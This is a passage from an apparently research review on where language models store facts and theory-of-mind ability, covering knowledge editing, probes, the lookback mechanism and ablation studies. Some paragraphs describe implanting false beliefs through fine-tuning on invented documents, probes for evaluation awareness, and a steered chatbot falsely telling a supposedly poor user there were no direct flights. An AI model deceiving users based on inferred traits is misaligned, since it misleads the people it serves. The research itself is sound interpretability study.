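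Some recent results are more favourable to tracing. In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. In a model that handles images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers. The traced layers score 75.0 on a demanding test of generalization, against 70.9 for the last three. These results compare whole layers, whereas those of Hase and colleagues concern differences between facts, so the two are compatible. Tracing may identify a region that is good for editing facts in general but give little information about where to edit a particular fact.

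A location can also look special because of how researchers test it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, attention heads selected by probes at first looked far better than random heads for steering what a model writes, but they proved no better. The initial difference probably arose because the first edit used the same activation statistics as the probes. With the best possible edit, five of 24 single heads picked at random were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had a high probe score.

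The layer a fact traces to also changes with the wording of the prompt. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 12, 16 or 20. The form of the knowledge matters too. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in GPT-J the formula for a rule traces to layers 2 to 4, while worked instances of the same rule trace to layers 13 to 15.

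### The original answer often survives

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits override facts or replace them. They looked for a single set of weights in the edited layer whose removal would undo many unrelated edits. They trained a mask, which sets the selected weights to zero, on 3,000 edits and then applied it to 1,700 others. The mask was the same for every edit, so it couldn't supply the original answer to each question, and if those answers came back, the model must still have contained them.

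After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the original answer in only 0.2% of cases. When a mask removed 10% of the edited layer's weights, the model preferred the original answer for 82% of unseen edits, and for 77% its top prediction matched the unedited model's. Across three models and both editing methods, the mask reversed 68% to 82% of unseen edits. According to Holmov and colleagues, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and later attention heads attend to it so heavily that the original fact no longer reaches the output. When the researchers blocked the weights selected by the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%.

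A change of context can bring the old answer back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question. An edited Llama 3 model then gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME and 73% after AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to disturb other knowledge less. These rates overstate the problem for ordinary edits, because the researchers selected cases prone to it and because text about the old answer makes that answer more likely anyway. But they also found attention heads in the later layers that still carried the original fact and helped bring back the old answer.

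*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to undo an edit and restore the original outputs using only the edited weights. Fine-tuning can also remove an edit, but *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that the model may then give a third answer instead of its original one. In one case, the model answered "Paris" originally, "Philadelphia" after the edit, and "London" after fine-tuning.

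### The same method localizes grammar

The other evidence for localized facts came from Dai and colleagues, who attributed each fact to about four neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same scoring method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences where it had to choose between words such as "this" and "these" to match a noun. One neuron stood out for "this" and "that", and a different one for "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in every plural word pair they tested and in no singular pair.

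Switching off the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words, including some that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of grammar or facts.

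Changing the neurons also had a limited effect on the model's output. Suppressing them shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

The counts of two neurons for grammar and four for a fact don't show that the two are similarly localized, because Niu and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, set their cut-off to leave only a handful. Niu and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the scores were from prompt to prompt, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, and grammar and facts again fell within the same range. Grammar is a general ability that nearly every sentence requires, so a short list of neurons for a fact is no evidence that facts are stored differently from general abilities.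 Many facts may not even have a fixed list, since *Knowledge Localization* (2024) finds that the neurons often change with the wording of the question.

### Edits that don't carry over

If an edit replaced a fact, the model should use the new version wherever the fact matters. Models edited with ROME usually do this for simple paraphrases. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test with facts from 25 fields. Its related questions include paraphrases, alternative names, reversed questions, and questions that combine the new fact with others. For example, after an edit about the state where someone discovered a meteorite, one question is about the lowest temperature ever recorded in that state. The table gives the paper's scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

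| Method | Edited statement | Related questions | Other answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

After editing with ROME, the model learned many of the statements but answered related questions no better. The last row suggests that the model can work out many of the consequences when it reads the new fact, though the examples in the prompt also helped. When the fact is edited in instead, it doesn't reach the parts of the model that would use it.

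ROME's formula helps explain this, because an edit has little effect on keys that don't overlap with the edited subject's. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still continued a prompt beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. Changing the answer for who treats a "toothache" from a dentist to a lawyer had no effect on the answer for "tooth pain".

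Editing is not the only reason models fail reversed questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that left-to-right models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training often can't answer the reverse question either. An engineer who wants to remove a fact may therefore have to find each direction separately.

An edit that depends on the subject's key can also be too broad. *Relation Also Knows*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, describes an edit that changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British but also changed what the model said about his wife. ROME intervenes at the end of the name, before the model has read which relation the question is about. When Liu and colleagues added the tracing noise to the relation words instead of the name, the largest effects appeared at the last of those words and extended into later layers. The location that tracing finds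 therefore depends on which words the researcher corrupts.

Newer editing methods still often fail to carry a change through to its logical consequences. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model correctly answered every question that used another name for the subject, but only 21% of those that required a logical inference. With MEMIT, it answered 19% of the inference questions correctly. On one type of two-step question, every method scored zero.

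Timing is part of the problem with two-step questions. To name the mayor of the Space Needle's city, a model has to identify the city early enough for later layers to look up its mayor. If the edited fact becomes available too late, the layers that could have used it have already run. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, from roughly 16% to 32%. Apparently, an edited fact has to be available in more than one place to work like one the model learned in training.

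Training that doesn't target a chosen location can implant a claim more deeply than a localized edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely applied the false claim in these tasks. Models fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true often applied it, and they kept asserting it when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, because Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits.

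### What "localized" can mean for facts

The evidence supports the limited claim that an engineer can usually override a model's answer to a direct question by changing one or a few layers, with modest damage to similar facts. But a successful edit doesn't show how widely the original fact was spread through the network, or how much the weights that stored it are also used for other things.

Researchers' success at editing facts also doesn't show that facts are more localized than social reasoning. When Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL write "the authors is", the error hardly spread to other subjects, such as "the pilots". They had changed one association between words and left the grammatical rule intact. ROME works well on facts because a fact, at least in a direct question, is close to being a single association. Working out what another person believes is more like applying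 a grammatical rule, since the answer depends on the story and there is no single output to substitute. To compare the two fairly, researchers have to disable the weights behind each kind of ability and measure what else the model loses.

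## How does a model represent other people and what they believe?

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and then Sally comes back. The psychologist asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

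Researchers test theory of mind in language models by giving them written stories about what characters believe. The leading models now match humans on many of these tests, according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, but small changes to a test can still make them fail. If a story looks like the classic false-belief task but the character's belief is true, a model may still treat it as false. A model may also correctly predict what someone believes but not act on that prediction. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer seem to be more robust, as *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found using established tests and altered versions.

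A model can also score well without tracking beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked a small model what one character thinks another character thinks about the colour of a cup. When the story mentioned only one colour, the model was right 94% of the time. When it mentioned two, the score fell to 28%, which is worse than picking one of the two at random. The model had done well on the easier version because it could copy the only colour in the story. Researchers therefore can't tell from test scores alone how a model arrives at its answers, and have looked for evidence in its activations.

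### Reading beliefs with probes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) showed that probes can decode a character's beliefs from a language model's activations. In one story, from the BigToM benchmark, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in another. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character would believe it.

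Many heads carried enough information to tell whether the statement was true, and the best one gave 97.8% accuracy. For Noor's view, most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers did, and the best of these gave 78.3%. A third kind of probe, which had to get both answers right at once, reached 79.0%, where guessing would give 25%.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the first kind of probe as reading the model's own belief. That interpretation may be too strong, because the probe only learns what is true in the story. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found that such a probe reached 95% even on a model with 70 million weights. The probe may need to do little more than match the statement to the last change in the story.

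To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected heads, while the model answered questions, in the direction that the third probe associated with "the character thinks so, but it is false". The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this change. The last column counts only the stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

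| Model | False-belief version | True-belief version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 33 | 95 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, after | 66 | 85 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, before | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, after | 74 | 63 | 38 |

Pushing in random directions had almost no effect, but strengthening the signal in a few heads made Mistral-7B much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek-7B improved on one version but got worse on the other, so the change seems mainly to have biased it towards the false-belief answer. Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 57.5%. But strengthening a signal in a few heads disrupts the model less than deleting them, so the stable score doesn't show that its other abilities would survive without those heads.

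How accurately a probe can read a character's belief also depends heavily on the prompt. Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on the residual streams of 12 models, then altered the prompts without changing the correct answers. Adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story made the character's belief harder to read. A note that the belief statement referred to the end of the story also made it harder, though the researchers had expected the note to help. Probes for what was true in the story stayed around 95% accurate or higher. The character's belief was easier to read in larger models and in models fine-tuned for chat, and accuracy was up to 29 percentage points higher for the chat version of Llama-2-7B than for the original.

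Bortoletto and colleagues also strengthened the signal. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect statements about a character's belief, and added this average to the residual stream. The 13-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model then answered both versions correctly for 91% of stories, up from 47%, so it could evidently do the task better than it did unaided.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that similar probes work on models that process video. None of these studies explains how the model works out what a character believes.

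### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced step by step how a language model tracks what characters believe. They wrote a set of simple stories, called CausalToM, in which two characters each fill an opaque container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The right answer to what Bob believes the bottle contains is "beer". The right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

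The model first gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, a pattern in the activations that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. The model then uses these IDs in an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a *lookback*. It puts one copy of an ID, the address, at an earlier token, next to the payload, which is information it may use later. It puts a second copy, the pointer, at a later token. An attention head at the later token finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the payload.

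The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. The head multiplies the residual stream at the later token t by one weight matrix to get a query, qₜ, and multiplies the stream at each earlier token s by another to get a key, kₛ. The attention that token s receives is proportional to

exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where d is the length of each key. Suppose the number in brackets is 6 for the matching address and 2 for another one. The matching token then receives e⁴, or about 55 times, as much attention as the other. Further weights determine what the head copies from it.

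To answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the model performs two lookbacks:

1. The *binding lookback* finds out which drink is relevant. At the token "beer", the model has stored the IDs of the first character and the first object as an address, with "first drink" as the payload. The question puts the same two IDs at the last token as a pointer. The match retrieves "first drink".
2. The *answer lookback* finds the word. "First drink" now serves as the pointer, and it matches a copy of the same ID at the token "beer". The payload is the word "beer" itself.

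The model uses a *visibility lookback* when the story states who can see whom. It gives a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" its own ID and stores one copy of the ID at that sentence and another at the tokens that follow. When the copies match, information about Carla reaches the later tokens, and the model can include what she did in Bob's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this information is Carla's ordering ID, but they can't confirm it using stories with only two characters.

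### Testing the account

Prakash and colleagues tested these steps on Llama-3-70B with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching between pairs of stories. They designed each pair so that, if their account was right, patching should change the model's answer to a particular new one. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly.

To test the answer lookback, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from another story into the original one. In the original story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup, so the correct answer is the second drink, "coffee". In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is the first drink, "tea".

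If the stream already contains the word "tea", the model should give that answer. If it contains only the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. When the researchers copied the stream at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore carries a reference to the answer for many layers before it retrieves the answer. Copying only a small subspace of the stream had the same effect as copying all of it.

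Similar experiments located the other steps.

| Layers | Token | Information found there |
|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | Sentence about who can see whom | Visibility ID |
| 20–34 | Characters and objects | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks | Address and payload for the binding lookback |
| 34–52 | Last token | Ordering ID of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The correct drink |

The visibility lookback appears between layers 24 and 31, where Prakash and colleagues could not change the answer by patching only the sentence about who can see whom or only the question. They had to patch both, as one would expect if an address in one place has to match a pointer in the other.

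Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave the same pattern of results, although the researchers did not repeat the subspace tests on these models. Qwen2.5-14B also used the mechanism in stories with three characters who can't see one another. When some of the three could see others, none of the larger models tested answered consistently, so there was no reliable behaviour to explain.

A character in CausalToM may not know what is in a container, but never has a false belief about it. BigToM includes false beliefs, and Llama-3-70B gave similar results on it, with the pointer at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. This evidence is preliminary, because BigToM's stories are too irregular for most of the experiments. Prakash and colleagues also found that the IDs occupied different subspaces in the two sets of stories. The model seems to follow the same procedure in both, but deleting the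 subspace found with CausalToM might leave belief tracking intact in other stories.

### Keeping belief apart from reality

To answer a false-belief question, a model needs to keep a character's belief separate from the truth. Steele and colleagues studied this with pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with 7 to 14 billion weights usually answered "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked the cup's actual color. The researchers searched for small subspaces of the activations that would change these answers when their values were copied from another text. They found two kinds of subspace, at different tokens.

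The researchers call the first a *value slot*. It is at the word for the colour, and copying it from a text with another colour changes the model's answer to that colour. A slot trained on questions about belief kept 87% to 95% of its usual effect on questions about reality, so the subspace that controls which colour the model gives is not specific to belief.

The second, which they call a *router*, is at the last token of the question. It determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. When completing "The cup is", the models usually gave the real colour, red. The researchers then copied the router from a text in which someone holds a belief about a different object, which is, say, green. The models now answered "blue", the believed colour of the cup, in every case. The copied router transferred the instruction to report a belief, but not the colour green.

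Steele and colleagues also removed the router without putting anything in its place. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero, and the model tended to give the real colour instead. Removing a random subspace of the same size (eight dimensions) had almost no effect. A separate router for reality behaved the same way, and the two barely overlapped. The removal was clean, but it affected activations at one token in sentences built from a few templates. The researchers didn't measure what else the model would lose if the router were removed everywhere.

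In a companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave three models of about 3 billion weights sentences in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, a film, the past, a hypothetical situation or someone's belief. A router trained on one type of context also controlled the others, with a transfer index of 0.71 to 0.89 depending on the model family, and belief did not stand out. These models apparently treat "Alice believes" much as they treat "in the painting" or "yesterday", so deleting the router for belief could also impair their handling of fiction and hypotheticals.

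The sentences in the companion study state what the character believes, but in the Sally story the reader has to infer it from what Sally saw. In a study of belief and reality, Steele and colleagues found that both kinds of belief end up in largely the same value slot, but inferred beliefs need an extra step. When they changed which of two painters an observer had seen, the models' answers about the observer's belief changed in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, similar information about who saw what almost never changed the answer.

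### What a model infers about its user

A chatbot can also form a representation of the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user was, for example, an adolescent or someone with little schooling. At the end of each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the residual stream at its last token.

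The researchers also tested whether the model used this information. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once while the researchers pushed its activations towards one value of the attribute and once while they pushed them towards the opposite value. GPT-4 then had to identify which answer went with which value.

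| Attribute | Categories | Best probe accuracy | Answers told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 97% |

Some effects were hard to spot from the answer alone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

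The added sentence asks for the attribute, so these probes might only show that the model can work it out when prompted. But Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message, where nothing asks for the attribute, and these were 91% to 96% accurate. These probes also steered the answers better, and the last column of the table gives their results. A greater concern is that the language model playing a man or a poor person in these conversations probably relies on stereotypes, which would make the attributes easier to read than in real conversations.

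Researchers have used the same technique to look for evaluation awareness. A model's guess about a user attribute, such as age, is in the activations and changes with the conversation. The associations behind the guess, such as which words and topics are typical of older people, must be in the weights and may be stored in much the same way as facts.

### A procedure instead of a stored item

A model answers "Where is the Space Needle?" from facts stored in its weights, but it answers "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" from the story it has been given. If Bob had filled the bottle with wine in the story, the same weights would produce "wine". For Bob's belief, the weights contain only a procedure, which assigns the IDs, matches pointers with addresses and copies what it finds. An engineer therefore has no stored fact about Bob to rewrite or delete.

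Much of this procedure isn't specific to reasoning about minds. Earlier research had found similar IDs in sentences such as "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", where they link each object to its colour. Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks are useful because a model processes a text before it is clear which details will be needed, so it has to store information in a form it can retrieve later. A model for chip design would have the same problem when tracking which register holds which value. If it uses the same weights to track registers and beliefs, an engineer who destroyed its ability to track beliefs in this way would also make it worse at designing chips.

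However, the evidence that the weights are shared is indirect. Prakash and colleagues tested lookbacks only in stories about belief, and they argue for a wider role based on the similarity to earlier findings. The companion study by Steele and colleagues is more direct because it compares belief with other contexts in the same model. But it shows that belief and the other contexts share directions in the activations, and different weights could write to the same directions.

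Belief tracking is localized in the sense that researchers can read and change it at particular tokens, in particular layers and within small subspaces. This kind of localization doesn't show how many weights produce the activations in those subspaces. Thousands of neurons and many attention heads may contribute to a subspace of eight dimensions.

The contrast with facts is also less sharp than these examples suggest. Recalling a fact involves a procedure too, because attention heads have to extract the right attribute from the information the model has assembled about the subject. And reasoning about people requires stored knowledge, for example that someone who doesn't see a swap will not know about it. Van Duijn and colleagues think models may learn such generalizations from fiction. The plot of *Little Red Riding Hood* depends on a girl not knowing that a wolf has taken her grandmother's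 place. If a model stores part of its understanding of people as associations like these, an engineer might be able to remove that part without changing the procedure for tracking who has what.

All of these experiments on belief also ask the model directly what is true or what someone believes, but the worry about manipulation concerns a model that takes account of people's beliefs without being asked. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that alters a model's representation of a belief while the model is interacting with others and has to use that belief unprompted. Using a belief unprompted may be separate from reporting it when asked, which the brain-injured patients described earlier could still do.

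If any step in the procedure is used only for reasoning about minds, it is probably the one that infers what someone believes from what they saw. Researchers also understand this step least. Prakash and colleagues are unsure what the visibility lookback retrieves, and Steele and colleagues did not locate the components that make the inference. To find out whether those components do anything else, researchers would have to disable them and test the model's other abilities, as ablation studies of social reasoning try to do.

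## Does social reasoning depend on a small set of weights or neurons?

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), Wu, Guo and colleagues found that changing fewer than 250,000 of a language model's 8 billion weights can sharply lower its scores on theory-of-mind tests. The same weights also help the model keep track of where words are in a text, which it needs for almost everything it does. The lower scores therefore may not mean that the model keeps its social reasoning in one small store that an engineer could delete.

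### The search for sensitive weights

Wu and colleagues used short stories that end with a missing word. In some, a character reads an incorrect label on a bag and doesn't look inside. In others, someone moves an object while its owner is away, as Anne does in the Sally story. The researchers looked for the weights that most affect the model's ability to fill in the missing word.

They measured the model's error with a loss, which is high when the model gives the right word a low probability. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as weight i changes. By the end of training, gradients from different texts roughly cancel out, so their average says little about which weights matter. A better guide is how steeply the loss curves upwards when a weight moves away from its trained value. The researchers estimated this with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which averages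 the squared gradients over n stories:

Fᵢ = (1/n) Σₛ gᵢ(s)²

Changing weight i by a small amount δ then raises the loss by about ½Fᵢδ². Squaring the gradients stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. If a weight has gradients of 2 and −2 on two stories, its average gradient is 0, but its F is 4.

In each weight matrix, Wu and colleagues marked the tiny fraction of weights with the highest F. Changing all of these weights made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so they recalculated F on a large sample of web pages and unmarked every weight whose F was also among the highest on those pages. They then set each weight that was still marked to the average of the unmarked weights in its matrix.

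The average theory-of-mind score fell from 61.7% to 49.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues write that as little as 0.001% of the weights is enough, but the masks they used for these two models marked 0.003% and 0.004%. They tried 25 mask sizes on each model, up to 0.005%, and reported the one that lowered the score most. Picking the lowest of 25 scores exaggerates the damage somewhat, though random changes did little harm at any of these sizes.

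### What else the changed weights do

The average score covers eight kinds of story, and only two involve a false belief. In the other six, the character's belief is true, for example because he saw his wife move the keys or because nobody moved them. A model that had lost only the ability to distinguish belief from reality would still pass these six by reporting where the keys are. The table separates the two groups, using the scores Wu and colleagues published for each kind of story, and a negative drop means the score improved.

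| Model | Average before | Average after | Drop on false-belief stories | Drop on true-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 31.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 30.0 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 50.9 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8 | 51.7 | −2.3 | 12.9 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Llama-3-8B got worse mainly at the false-belief stories, as one would expect if the weights were specific to theory of mind. Qwen2.5-7B got much worse at both these and the true-belief stories, in which the character's belief is correct. The next two models got worse mainly at the true-belief stories, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct even improved slightly on the false-belief ones.

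The changes also harmed other abilities. Most of the altered models did much worse than the originals at repeating a passage word for word, especially a longer one. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 22% in Llama-3-8B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. Most models also scored lower on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies, and fell less or even rose in global facts and high-school mathematics. Wu and colleagues infer that long-term memory stayed largely intact. The difference between subjects hints that facts depend less on these weights than social judgment does, but the subjects may also differ in how closely a model has to read the question.

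Most of the models tested keep track of word order with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. RoPE divides each of an attention head's queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and, before the head compares them, rotates every pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position i and a key k at position j, each pair contributes

qᵀ R((j − i)ω) k

to the score, where R is a rotation and ω is the speed at which that pair rotates. The score therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are. In the models with RoPE, the largest values in the queries and keys occur at certain speeds, and the sensitive weights cluster at the same speeds.

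Changing those weights also disturbed how the heads distribute attention. Heads normally give a lot of attention to the first token, which absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. After the change, some of that attention shifted to other tokens. In one example, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began to attend to commas.

Jamba's results support this explanation because it doesn't use RoPE and no mask size lowered its average score. It did about as well on the stories as the other models, so a model can pass these tests without such a set of weights. But Jamba is only one model, and unlike the others, it also combines attention with another type of layer.

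The method for excluding general-purpose weights may have missed many of them. It excludes a weight only if it ranks in the top few thousandths of a percent for ordinary text, so a weight just below that cut-off counts as specific to theory of mind. The researchers also measured the loss differently for the two lists. They used only the final word of each story, which the model has to find earlier in the text, but every word of the web pages, where many words are predictable without looking far back. Weights that help a model find earlier words could therefore rank high on the first list and low on the second, even if they have nothing to do with beliefs. Stories about moved objects without characters would have been a useful comparison.

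A journal version of the study appeared in August 2025 as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, said in a Stevens Institute of Technology announcement that models form beliefs using "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words". The evidence fits this claim better than the stronger claim that the weights store social knowledge. The weights resemble those of the invented ability B, which relies on a few parts that many other abilities also use. The results also don't show that theory of mind depends on these weights alone. Damaging a part can stop an ability that isn't located there, just as cutting a computer's power cable stops every program.

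### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists define some brain regions by what they respond to. To find such a region, they scan people during a task that requires a particular ability and during a closely matched task that doesn't, then look for where activity differs. They call this pair of tasks a functional localizer. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to language models.

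They worked with units, the coordinates of each layer's output. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all. To find the units that respond to language, AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and ranked the units by

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a unit's average activations for the two kinds of text, s₁² and s₂² are the variances of its activations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. A high t means the unit is reliably more active for sentences. The researchers then set the top 1% of units to zero.

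Ablating language units impaired language in all ten models tested. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing 1% of its units at random. After losing its language units, it wrote strings such as "foolfool". Ablating only 0.125% of the units noticeably lowered scores on grammar tests.

For theory of mind, the researchers used a localizer that works well on people. It consists of ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They then tested ten models on 620 short stories about moved objects. Ablating the theory-of-mind units hurt performance more than ablating random units in only four of the models. A localizer for demanding reasoning, which compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, worked in only three.

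Ten stories of each kind may be too few to identify units reliably. Even if no unit in Llama-3-8B distinguished the two kinds, about 1,300 units would pass a 1% significance threshold by chance, which is as many as the method selects. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested no model with more than 13 billion weights and used only one theory-of-mind benchmark.

Even the result for language doesn't show that language is separable from other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task presented in words. Ablating these units therefore has a strong but unselective effect. In contrast, people with damage to the brain's language regions can often still reason and do arithmetic.

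In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that neighbouring units on an artificial sheet would respond alike, much as neighbouring brain cells do. For each such contrast, they measured the difference between the units' responses to the two kinds of text, relative to how much the responses varied. This difference was 1.39 for the language localizer, 0.54 for the one based on mathematics, and only 0.15 for theory of mind. The theory-of-mind units did form a recognizable network, but they responded only slightly more strongly to false-belief questions than to the contrasting text.

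### When the maths units matter more

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the ablations on 11 language models and five models that also handle images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion weights, so small size was no longer an obvious explanation for failure. The researchers used the same stories to find the units, but now gave the language models three theory-of-mind tests, including one based on conversations between several characters.

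Jamaa and colleagues compared the top 1% of units with two control groups, random units and the units that the localizer ranked lowest. Ablating the top theory-of-mind units did no more harm to theory of mind than ablating either control group. On a mathematics test, ablating the lowest-ranked units did more harm than ablating the top ones.

The researchers then ablated the units found with the arithmetic localizer and gave the models the theory-of-mind tests again. On all three tests, this lowered scores more than ablating the theory-of-mind units had. Theory of mind may depend on general reasoning, or the arithmetic localizer might have selected units that matter for many tasks. Jamaa and colleagues scored the answers that the models wrote, so anything that impaired reading the question or choosing between the options would also have lowered the score.

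A basic weakness of localizers is that they select units by how they respond, regardless of how those units affect the answer. A unit may be more active during a false-belief story because the story mentions people, without helping the model work out what anyone believes. Units may also be the wrong parts to delete. Most features are directions across many coordinates, so zeroing one coordinate removes a little of many features but rarely all of any one. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stories and looking at activations inside the layers as well as at their outputs.

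### A small effect with more stories

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used many more stories. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 texts modelled on materials from four brain-imaging studies, 100 for each condition. The texts covered false beliefs and desires, the intentions behind ironic or deceitful remarks, moral responsibility, and economic games.

Some of the controls were also closer matches. In one story about a game, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to one euro, and Ben rejects it. One version asks what Ben believes about Nora's intentions, and the other asks how much money Ben will have. Both versions use the same story, so a difference in activations can't come from its subject matter.

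The researchers tested 20 models on theory of mind and pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). In each model, they ablated the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of text, up to 1% of all units. As a control, they ablated an equal number of the units that responded least differently.

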